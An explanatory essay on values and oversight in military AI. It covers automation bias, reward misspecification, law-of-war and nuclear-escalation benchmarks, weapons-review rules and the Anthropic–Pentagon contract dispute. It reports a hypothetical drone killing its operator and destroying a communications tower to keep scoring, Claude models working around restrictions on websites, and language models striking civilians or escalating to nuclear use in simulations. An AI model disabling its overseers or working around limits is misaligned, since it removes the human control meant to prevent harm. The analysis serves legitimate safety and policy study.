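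However, fact-checkers can correct an article later, while this policy would let 20 mistaken strikes go ahead without anyone reviewing them. The policy also depends on the program giving low confidence scores when it is likely to be wrong. A program that uses an old file may label a school as an arms depot with a high confidence score.

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for time-critical defence. Five seconds is too short for an officer to find out who is in a building. It is also less than the shortest limit in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, where people only had to compare the shapes of wings and tails.

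### From the laboratory to combat

The cadets earned a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the survey, whatever they answered. A real officer may kill a family by approving the wrong strike, or lose his own soldiers by refusing the right one. Those stakes could make him more careful, or afraid to contradict the system. Unlike the cadets, who worked from a printed table, he may also know the area, have better data and be able to call a colleague.

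Bad advice is also much more common in the laboratory than in the field. A participant who receives it half the time has good reason to stay alert, while an officer may see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. That is roughly what happened to the Patriot crews. If a program's errors fall from 100 to 20 in 1,000, and the reviewer, now less alert, catches 30 percent of them instead of 60 percent, he will catch 6 errors instead of 60.

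Short experiments, such as the cadets' survey, which took a median of 12 minutes, also miss slow changes. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre discusses the worry that soldiers who leave ethical decisions to software will gradually lose the ability to make them.

Armed forces could close much of this gap themselves. During an exercise lasting several days, a headquarters could slip 50 files with known errors into a queue of 2,000 targets, then count how many of the flawed files officers approve and how many good targets they refuse. If it gave some officers 20 seconds per file, others two minutes and others ten minutes, it would also learn how long a useful check takes.

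## Whether trained values hold in war

Human reviewers miss some of a machine's mistakes, and when a fast missile is incoming they have no time to review its decisions at all. In both cases, people depend on the values that designers built into the machine. Those values can fail because training rewarded the wrong thing, because the war differs from the training data, or because testers never tried the cases that turned out to matter.

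### Rewarding the wrong thing

Engineers train many systems by scoring what they do and adjusting them until the score rises. The score only stands in for what the engineers want, so if a system can raise it in some other way, training will push the system in that direction. Researchers call such a score a *misspecified reward*.

The best-known military example is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites. Its operator sometimes forbade an attack, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that it was a thought experiment,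 and that the Air Force had never run it. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves, but its logic is sound, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator vetoes four attacks. If the drone obeys, it gets 60 points. If it silences the operator, it can attack all ten sites and get 100. A 50-point penalty for harming the operator reduces that to 50, so obeying scores higher. But destroying the tower carries no penalty, so the drone can still get 100 that way.

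The designers could also give points for obeying a veto, but each fix like this closes only the loophole they have noticed. At 10 points per veto, the drone gets 100 whether it obeys or destroys the tower. At 12 points, it gets 108 for obeying, but it could get 120 by proposing ten attacks that it expects the operator to veto.

A system can exploit such a loophole only if it can discover, by trial or by reasoning, that the tower matters. The software that steers a small drone towards a marked lorry can't do that. Language models that carry out tasks by themselves come closer. In its October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, and none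 of the actions involved weapons. But the models sometimes worked around limits even though Anthropic trains them to respect human oversight.

Scores can also go wrong by leaving out legal compliance. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) graded battle plans written by language models on a ten-point scale: up to three points for the choice of targets, three for how forces were allocated, two for timing and two for protecting the plan's own troops. A developer who trained a model on these ten points alone would not penalise it for planning to shell a hospital. Li and colleagues measured legal compliance separately, because they thought earlier tests could give high marks to a model that recommended serious violations.

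DARPA's In the Moment programme scores how closely a machine matches a person, but a machine can get a perfect score while disagreeing with that person in every scenario. The score is 1 minus the distance between the machine's average value on an attribute, such as moral desert, and the target value (Kitware, 2025). Suppose a medic favours the better-behaved patient in half of the scenarios, which gives him a value of 0.5. A machine that favours that patient only in the other half has the same average, so it gets a perfect score.

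### What In the Moment found

That gap is possible in theory, but the programme's results suggest that its machines pick up some of a person's priorities. Kitware's system matched most of its alignment targets better than an unaligned baseline did, and its average alignment score was 31 percent higher.

The programme's evaluators then tested whether this mattered to the people who might rely on such a system. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues recruited 75 American military medical staff, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They first measured how much weight each person gave to whether a patient was to blame for the situation, whether the patient belonged to the same unit, their own safety, and searching for more casualties rather than staying with current ones. They then showed each participant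 the decisions of an AI that matched their priorities, one that clashed with them and one that was unaligned.

The aligned AI came significantly closer to its target than the baseline on all four attributes, and it also did so when McVay and colleagues combined several attributes and when they swapped the underlying language model. Participants who had to choose between the two delegated to the aligned AI 85 percent of the time. Alignment correlated only weakly (about 0.22) with how much they said they trusted a system, so differences in alignment accounted for roughly 5 percent of the differences in trust.

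This is good evidence that a machine can apply a chosen set of priorities to new triage questions, but not that its decisions were right. Triage scenarios like those of Hu and colleagues often have no right answer, so the machine succeeds if it decides as a particular person would. The patients in Kitware's work were also simulated, and nobody was trying to deceive the system.

The medics' answers to the written questions predicted what they did later in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated first and how they responded to a threat. This is encouraging for values that people settle in advance, because the medics' priorities carried over from a calm setting to a more stressful one. But a machine that copies their written answers may not carry those priorities over in the same way.

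### Knowing the law and following it

Some questions about the law of war have right answers, and language models answer many of them correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military rules on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. Each question had three options, so guessing would get about a third right. The models whose averages the paper lists scored between 81 and 95 percent. They did best on clearly structured rules and worst on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

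One of the questions shows how little such a score can reveal. A unit expects to kill 15 civilians if it destroys a target of significant military value, and the model must pick the main constraint on the attack. The correct option only states the rules of proportionality and precaution. A model can choose it without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which is what the officer has to decide.

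*WARBENCH* tests how well models apply the law. Li and colleagues built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models what to do. Three language models graded the answers using checklists that experts in military law had made from the legal principles. The three commercial models did best, complying with 85 to 92 percent of the legal constraints they faced. Three large models that anyone can download complied with 76 to 82 percent, and three models small enough to run on a laptop with 31 to 39 percent.

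A model that complied with 92 percent of such constraints would violate 80 out of a thousand. Li and colleagues chose scenarios with built-in legal conflicts, so a model should do better on routine targets, and newer models may do better on both. However, the grading is too imprecise to show much about small differences. In a check on 27 scenarios, the two graders built on the best commercial models each agreed with human experts on 25, an error rate of about 7 percent, which is almost as high as the best model's violation rate.

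Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27 percent, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19 percent. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The best models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when several military aims competed.

Models that named the relevant legal constraint usually complied with it, so most violations seem to have come from failing to identify the constraint. Having models reason in writing before they answer may be a simple way to improve compliance. When five of the models did this, their compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Refusals were a poor guide to whether an act was legal. The commercial models all refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused similarly violent ones from the former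 Soviet Union. The commercial models' training had apparently made them cautious about a particular topic rather than a kind of act.

A simulation can show what happens when one decision leads to another, which a single question can't. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts, and in each one a single language model controlled six invented countries. In each of 14 turns, a country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from sending messages to bombing a refugee camp. The table gives the results for purely civilian targets.

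| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian target struck | Average civilian targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 |

GPT-4o was also one of the two best models in *ARMOR 2025*, with 95.4 percent. The two results are compatible because a model can answer questions about the rule correctly, follow it in more than 99 percent of its decisions, and still break it in a third of its wars. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make up to 252 decisions, so 1.5 civilian strikes could be as little as 0.6 percent of them.

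The strikes also came in clusters. GPT-4o struck civilian targets in a third of its simulations and averaged 1.5 strikes across all of them, or about 4.5 in each simulation where it struck any. For the other two models, the figure is slightly above five. The models' strikes also became more harmful as a conflict went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an estimated death toll based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the targets the models struck rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after the first few turns would have made the models look safer.

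These were general-purpose models playing a game, and the menu included atrocities that no military planning tool would list. A developer could have prevented every strike on the refugee camp by deleting that option. Deleting the option to strike the railway station would be harder to justify, because soldiers use railways too and attacking one is sometimes lawful.

### When the war looks different

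When In the Moment was starting, Matt Turek of DARPA warned that approaches that rely mainly on training data "can be notoriously brittle", according to Army Technology. A system learns patterns that held in its examples, and some of them stop holding when conditions change. Engineers call such a change *distribution shift*. It happens in civilian settings such as hospitals too, but in war, an enemy who learns what a system looks for will cause it deliberately by hiding those things, imitating them or putting them next to a school.

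The nine models in *WARBENCH* planned best in open country and in wars between states of similar strength. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, scored 0.94 out of 1 for the tactical quality of its plans in open or desert terrain and 0.80 in cities. DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell from 0.85 to 0.64. Li and colleagues suggest that the training data contained more about conventional wars because textbooks and archives describe them more thoroughly. Most of the wars in the test set were civil wars or insurgencies, where fighters often wear no uniform.

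The models also did worse when given less information. With 20 percent of the sentences removed from each scenario, Claude's average fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. With 40 percent removed it fell to 0.74, and with 60 percent removed to 0.52. Beyond that point the models seldom became more cautious or asked for clarification. If a scenario still gave troop numbers but not details about terrain and nearby civilians, they often just compared the numbers. A value such as protecting civilians can't affect a decision if the model no longer considers whether civilians are present.

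False information hurt performance more than missing information did. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 percent of the tactical details with contradictory reports from apparently credible sources, Claude's score fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version and ignore the conflict. The scores measure tactical judgment rather than legality, but proportionality depends on the same facts. An enemy who can plant a few false reports about where families are sheltering could make a well-trained model misjudge the harm an attack would do to them.

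The hardware in the field may also differ from that in the laboratory. A drone has little room for computers, so engineers may compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely. The table shows how this compression affected the three small models.

| Model | Tactical quality, before and after | Legal compliance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.22 to 0.12 | 35.0% to 12.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.19 to 0.15 | 38.5% to 14.5% |
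| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 to 0.10 | 31.0% to 7.5% |

All three models planned poorly even before compression, which reduced their legal compliance by a larger proportion than their tactical quality. If lawyers approve the full version of a model and soldiers receive the compressed one, the approval is little evidence of how the soldiers' version will behave. The compressed models were also slow, taking an average of 17 to 20 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop, which is too long for a ship that has six seconds to launch. For now, the method that can express the most detailed values is poorly suited to the weapons that leave people the least time.

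### Crises that last many turns

Researchers have used simulated crises to study whether models stay restrained when they are losing. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their decisions. This is the most useful comparison among these studies because it includes people, but the models are now old.

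Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a choice with a more violent one to represent an accident.

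Each model played 14 games, counting a game against itself as two. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. The models could choose from eight concessions, but no model ever made one, even when it was losing badly.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it escalated to tactical nuclear strikes 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it escalated to them every time and won three quarters of its games against the other models. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look too passive and shown almost nothing about how it behaved when defeat was close. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the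 deadline may not explain the whole change.

The game itself probably explains some of the violence. Every game ended with a winner, and the models could take into account that being behind at the deadline meant final defeat. This resembles a misspecified reward, since deaths did not count against the winner. Payne considers the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders face consequences that players don't. He did not have people play the same games, and they might also have used nuclear weapons.

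*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found much less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied which country had the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time and chose threats 8 to 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

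GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and repetition explains some of the difference between them. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons each turn, regardless of earlier turns, it would use them at least once in about 28 percent of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). GPT-5.2 did so in 64 percent. The rest presumably comes from the crisis itself, because each escalation worsens the situation in which the model makes its next decision.

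Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the prompts. For 24 percent, the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear threat or strike and sometimes did not. A commander who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Five human advisers might also disagree, and the study has no human answers for comparison, but a single adviser who changed his mind about nuclear threats when asked again would soon be dismissed.

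The models' choices also varied by country. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Telling a model that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

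### How much a test can rule out

A model that passes every test may still fail in war. If a system fails in a share *f* of cases, it passes *n* independent tests with a probability of (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A system that fails in 2.2 percent of cases has a 5 percent chance of passing all 136 scenarios in *WARBENCH*, so a system with a perfect score could still fail that often. At that rate, a campaign of 13,000 strikes, like the one in Iran, would include about 286 failures. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

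A simulator can run 30,000 tests overnight, but the results are useful only if the tests resemble the war. Ten conditions, such as light, weather and the number of civilians, with five levels each, make almost 10 million combinations. Testers can run a sample of these, since most similar combinations will give similar results, but they can't test for a trick that the enemy hasn't invented yet. Later training can also weaken restraints that a model learned earlier, so good test results apply only to the version tested.

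People therefore need a way to correct the values after the war has begun. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), control includes the ability to reset goals, because nobody can choose all of them at the start. Control also requires a working cycle of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.

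The length of that cycle determines how much harm a bad value does. Suppose a system strikes 1,000 targets a day and misjudges 1 percent of them because of a rule nobody thought to question. If reports of the deaths take three days to reach someone who can change the rule, the system will carry out 30 wrongful strikes before the correction. If they take three hours, and strikes are spread evenly over the day, it will carry out one or two.

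### Which values training can fix

The strongest reason for optimism is that training works well on faults researchers can measure. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten such faults, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. If a military can measure how often a planning assistant hides its doubts, it can probably train the assistant to hide them less often, although success with small models doesn't guarantee success with large ones.

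Fixed prohibitions suit this approach because people can agree on what counts as a breach. In the benchmark where models gave unstable advice about nuclear threats, every model advised states against acquiring nuclear weapons in at least 99 percent of its answers, and its answers nearly always agreed when it was asked the same question again.

Payne's games show a similar contrast. Claude escalated to nuclear threats and tactical strikes in most games, but it never started an all-out nuclear war, with or without a deadline. Claude played only fourteen games, which is too few to prove much. A model that started an all-out war in 19 percent of its games would still have about a 5 percent chance of starting none in fourteen.

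Designers also don't have to rely on training alone to enforce a prohibition. A separate program, like Arkin's ethical governor, can block any strike on a hospital on a no-strike list, whatever the model recommends. It will fail if the list is wrong, but a long campaign or many contradictory reports won't weaken it.

Proportionality is much harder to train because experienced officers weigh civilian deaths differently, so there is no agreed score to train on. A model could learn one officer's answers, as In the Moment's machines learn a medic's, and then face situations unlike any he was asked about. Disproportionate force was the most common violation in *WARBENCH*, and even the best models still made some errors of this kind. These tests give no evidence that a model can yet judge proportionality reliably in an unfamiliar setting.

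Designers can avoid some of these judgments by forbidding the system to strike on its own when it detects any civilian within range of the blast, and having it refer those cases to a person. If 30 of every 100 launchers have civilians nearby, the machine handles 70 alone and an officer decides about the other 30, some of which will drive away before he decides. The rule is easy to train and test, but it still depends on the machine detecting the civilians, and an enemy can exploit it like any other fixed rule.

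## Who sets the values and who can check them

A rule against striking near civilians protects them only if someone adopts it, builds it into the machine and checks that the finished machine follows it. If the same people do all three jobs, nobody independent checks their work. Armed forces already divide these jobs to some extent, but they designed most of their procedures for weapons that do not change after approval.

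### The legal review

States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, must review any new weapon, means or method of warfare they study, develop, acquire or adopt. Article 36 requires them to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty, but its military has reviewed weapons under its own rules since 1974.

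The International Committee of the Red Cross published a guide to these reviews in 2006. A lawyer who follows it works roughly like this:

1. Collect the technical description, the test results and an account of how the armed forces intend to use the weapon.
2. Check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers.
3. If none does, ask whether normal use would break a general rule, for example because nobody can aim the weapon at a specific military target.
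4. Approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it on conditions.

A lawyer reviewing a rifle can leave most questions about civilians to the soldier. If a weapon picks its own targets, the lawyer has to ask how reliably the software distinguishes launchers from lorries, and so takes on some of the work a commander would otherwise do at the time of the attack. Suppose tests show that the weapon hits one lorry for every 50 launchers in the desert and one for every five in towns. The lawyer could approve it for the desert only, but that condition protects people in towns only if somebody turns it into a software setting or an order.

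Under Article 36, each state reviews its own weapons, with no outside inspectorate, and can keep the results secret. Only a minority of states are known to have a standing procedure for these reviews. It is also unsettled whether a program like Maven counts as a means or method of warfare. The bombs it helps to assign have already passed their reviews, so on a narrow reading no lawyer has to review the software that proposes the targets. A broader reading that includes the software makes more sense, because an attack with a lawful weapon is still unlawful if the target is.

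### Appropriate levels of judgment

The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in 2012. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person in the loop, though it is widely misunderstood as doing so.

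The US government explained in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. Some flexibility is sensible, since a crew with six seconds to launch cannot deliberate like a planner with days to prepare. But if a programme manager argues that choosing the search area is enough human judgment for a new drone, an inspector has no figure in the directive to check that claim against, and the answer depends on the officials who review the drone.

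The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve before formal development starts. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. A working group that includes the Pentagon's lawyers, chief AI officer and director of operational testing advises these officials. Reviewing twice is useful because the officials have only a design and a test plan to judge at first, but before fielding they can compare what the developers built with what they promised.

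Developers must test a system in realistic conditions and show that it is robust enough to keep the probability and consequences of failure low. The 2023 version adds that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways its designers did not intend.

The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, munitions that a person steers by hand, or software that isn't part of a weapon. It therefore leaves out computer networks, where the case for machine speed is strongest, and planning tools such as Maven. The House bill is meant to cover such tools by extending the directive to mission planning.

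Some weapons covered by the directive don't need the senior review. One exemption covers supervised defences that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or massive attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. Phalanx qualifies, as would a Patriot battery guarding a base. The exemption is reasonable given the need for speed, but it means the weapons with the best-documented accidents can be exempt from the senior review.

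Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, are exempt too. How much the operator decides depends heavily on how large a group may be. An operator who selects four lorries on a screen has plainly chosen the targets, but one who selects "the launchers in the northern valley" has bundled his decisions in the way Hill and Gerras describe. Mark Gubrud, a critic of the directive, complained in 2015 that weapons that find and attack targets by themselves could pass as semi-autonomous and avoid certification.

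Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any urgent-need waiver of the senior review and to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The Pentagon must also submit a yearly report through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Legislators can use these reports to ask questions, though often only after a weapon is in the field.

The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the directive in 2026. In March, the Congressional Research Service still treated the version of 25 January 2023 as current. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the directive's definitions because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

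### When the model changes

Retraining a model restarts part of this process. The directive requires new tests, but the senior officials must sign again only if the new version differs enough from the one they approved. The Red Cross guide calls for another legal review when a modification changes what a weapon does.

That is easy to apply when engineers fix a loose cable or add a new type of target. Retraining is harder to classify because it can change which objects the system attacks even when the target list, matching threshold and code stay the same.

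Suppose the approved version of a drone's software makes 50 errors in 1,000 tests, five of them near schools. Engineers retrain it on pictures of launchers under snow, and in the same tests the new version makes 40 errors, 15 of them near schools. It is more accurate overall but three times as likely to be wrong near a school. If the Pentagon required a new review only when overall accuracy fell, this version would be used without one.

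Reviews take longer than retraining. If a full review takes 60 days and the developer retrains every 14 days, version 5 will exist by the time lawyers approve version 1. A commander can then use version 1, whose weaknesses the enemy may have been studying for two months, or version 5, which no lawyer has reviewed.

Officials could avoid that choice by agreeing in advance on which changes to the software are allowed. They might let engineers retrain it on new pictures of the same targets if each version passes a fixed set of tests and stays within a separate limit on errors near schools. A new type of target or a move from desert to town would still need a full review. American regulators already approve some medical software on similar terms, and the approach suits drones at least as well, provided someone independent runs the tests.

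### Britain's wider net

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, not only in weapons. Project teams must assess ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The main parts of the ministry must also appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for how their organisation applies the ministry's ethical principles. These duties continue over a system's whole life. Military lawyers carry out the Article 36 review of weapons separately.

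A British version of Maven would therefore need an ethical assessment even if the lawyers decided it wasn't a weapon. In the United States, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI would apply to such a system, but the senior review would not.

Britain and the United States are closer on the human role. British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase. JSP 936 is also an internal instruction. The ministry writes the principles, appoints the officers who apply them and approves the results. It does not have to show the assessment to outsiders. Naming an officer makes it easier to find out later who accepted a risk, but an officer whose superiors want the system in service soon is not an independent check.

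### The quarrel over Claude

All these procedures assume that the government sets the values. In 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, insisted on setting two of them.

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Most of what follows comes from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept similar wording, "all lawful uses".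 Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Between then and 3 March, he and Hegseth also labelled the company a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The laws behind the label are meant to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of government systems. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Claude.

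According to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026), OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. In the part of the contract that OpenAI published, the Pentagon agreed not to let the models direct autonomous weapons by themselves where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That clause prohibits less than it seems to, because the department's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person in the loop. OpenAI argued that it had a further safeguard because its models would run only in the cloud, under its own safety software, and not on the weapons themselves.

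Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, because Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit appeals court, Washington | Three judges refuse to suspend the label under the second law |
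| 27 August | District court, California | Lin rules the government's measures unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit appeals court, Washington | The same three judges uphold the label under the second law, 2–1 |

In April the Washington judges compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. MeriTalk reported that after the ruling, contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that Anthropic could still work with other agencies.

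Lin agreed in August that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but she found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and she objected to that. Weinger (2026) reports in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that she noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after labelling it, which was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

The September majority relied on the other law's broader definition of risk, which covers the possibility that anyone, even with good intentions, might manipulate a product to deny its function. Anthropic answered that it had no back door or "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception, not at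 a company openly enforcing restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reasoning matters beyond this contract because, if a supplier's continuing control over training is itself a security risk, any supplier that builds values into its model and updates them gives the government grounds to exclude it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it.

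By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, including in Maven. According to iNews24, a Korean news site citing the BBC, the Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of so many systems, and it has expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. Removing a model that the government had called a danger took about seven months, and American forces used it in a war during that time.

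### Elected governments or suppliers

The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a company having a say. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote after the April ruling that control of the military belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

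On the practical side, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, feared that Anthropic might make its software stop working. He pointed out that the company could alter the model's guardrails and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) likewise argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military can't plan properly if a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

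There is a serious argument against letting AI companies set limits on military use. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a staff officer in the middle of an operation would need to remember what each tool allowed. People who admire Anthropic's limits might dislike another company's, which could, for instance, forbid using its model to defend a particular ally.

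Amodei defended the limit on weapons mainly by arguing that today's models are not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He didn't rule out such weapons permanently, and he offered to help with research on making them more reliable. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can lawfully buy many separate records about Americans, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of a person's life, so a promise to stay within the law protects people less than it used to.

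The claim that elected governments should decide is stronger as a principle than as a description of this case. Congress had passed no law settling when a machine may select and attack people. The rules were in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite as long as it notifies Congress afterwards. The phrase "all lawful purposes" therefore left the choice largely to whoever was running the Pentagon.

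Refusing to sell something is also different from commanding an army. The Pentagon found another supplier within hours, so Anthropic's refusal determined what Claude would do and little else. A supplier gains real power over operations only if the military can't replace it quickly, or if the supplier can interfere with a system already in use. The slow removal of Claude suggests that the military couldn't replace it quickly. That is a good reason to avoid depending on one supplier, but a weaker reason to ban that supplier from unrelated business.

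Neither of Anthropic's limits covered software that recommends targets for a person to approve. Amodei, who didn't know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike, told Bloomberg in June that such a use would not have broken the company's rules. Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon was therefore about a kind of weapon the Pentagon said it didn't want. Both sides accepted the use of AI to recommend targets for human approval, which was already under way.

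His answer also shows that a contract can do little by itself. A company that can't see how a classified customer uses its model has to trust the customer to keep the terms. Values trained into the model don't depend on that trust, but they require the customer to trust the company's account of the training.

### More weapons to review

While the courts were considering these cases, the administration was trying to speed up military use of AI. In June, Trump directed the armed forces and national-security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Hegseth then created a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

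On 30 September he announced a larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the command should overhaul how the Pentagon buys, tests and deploys drones, and that the Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them. That would triple its spending on autonomous warfare.

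*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable from a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

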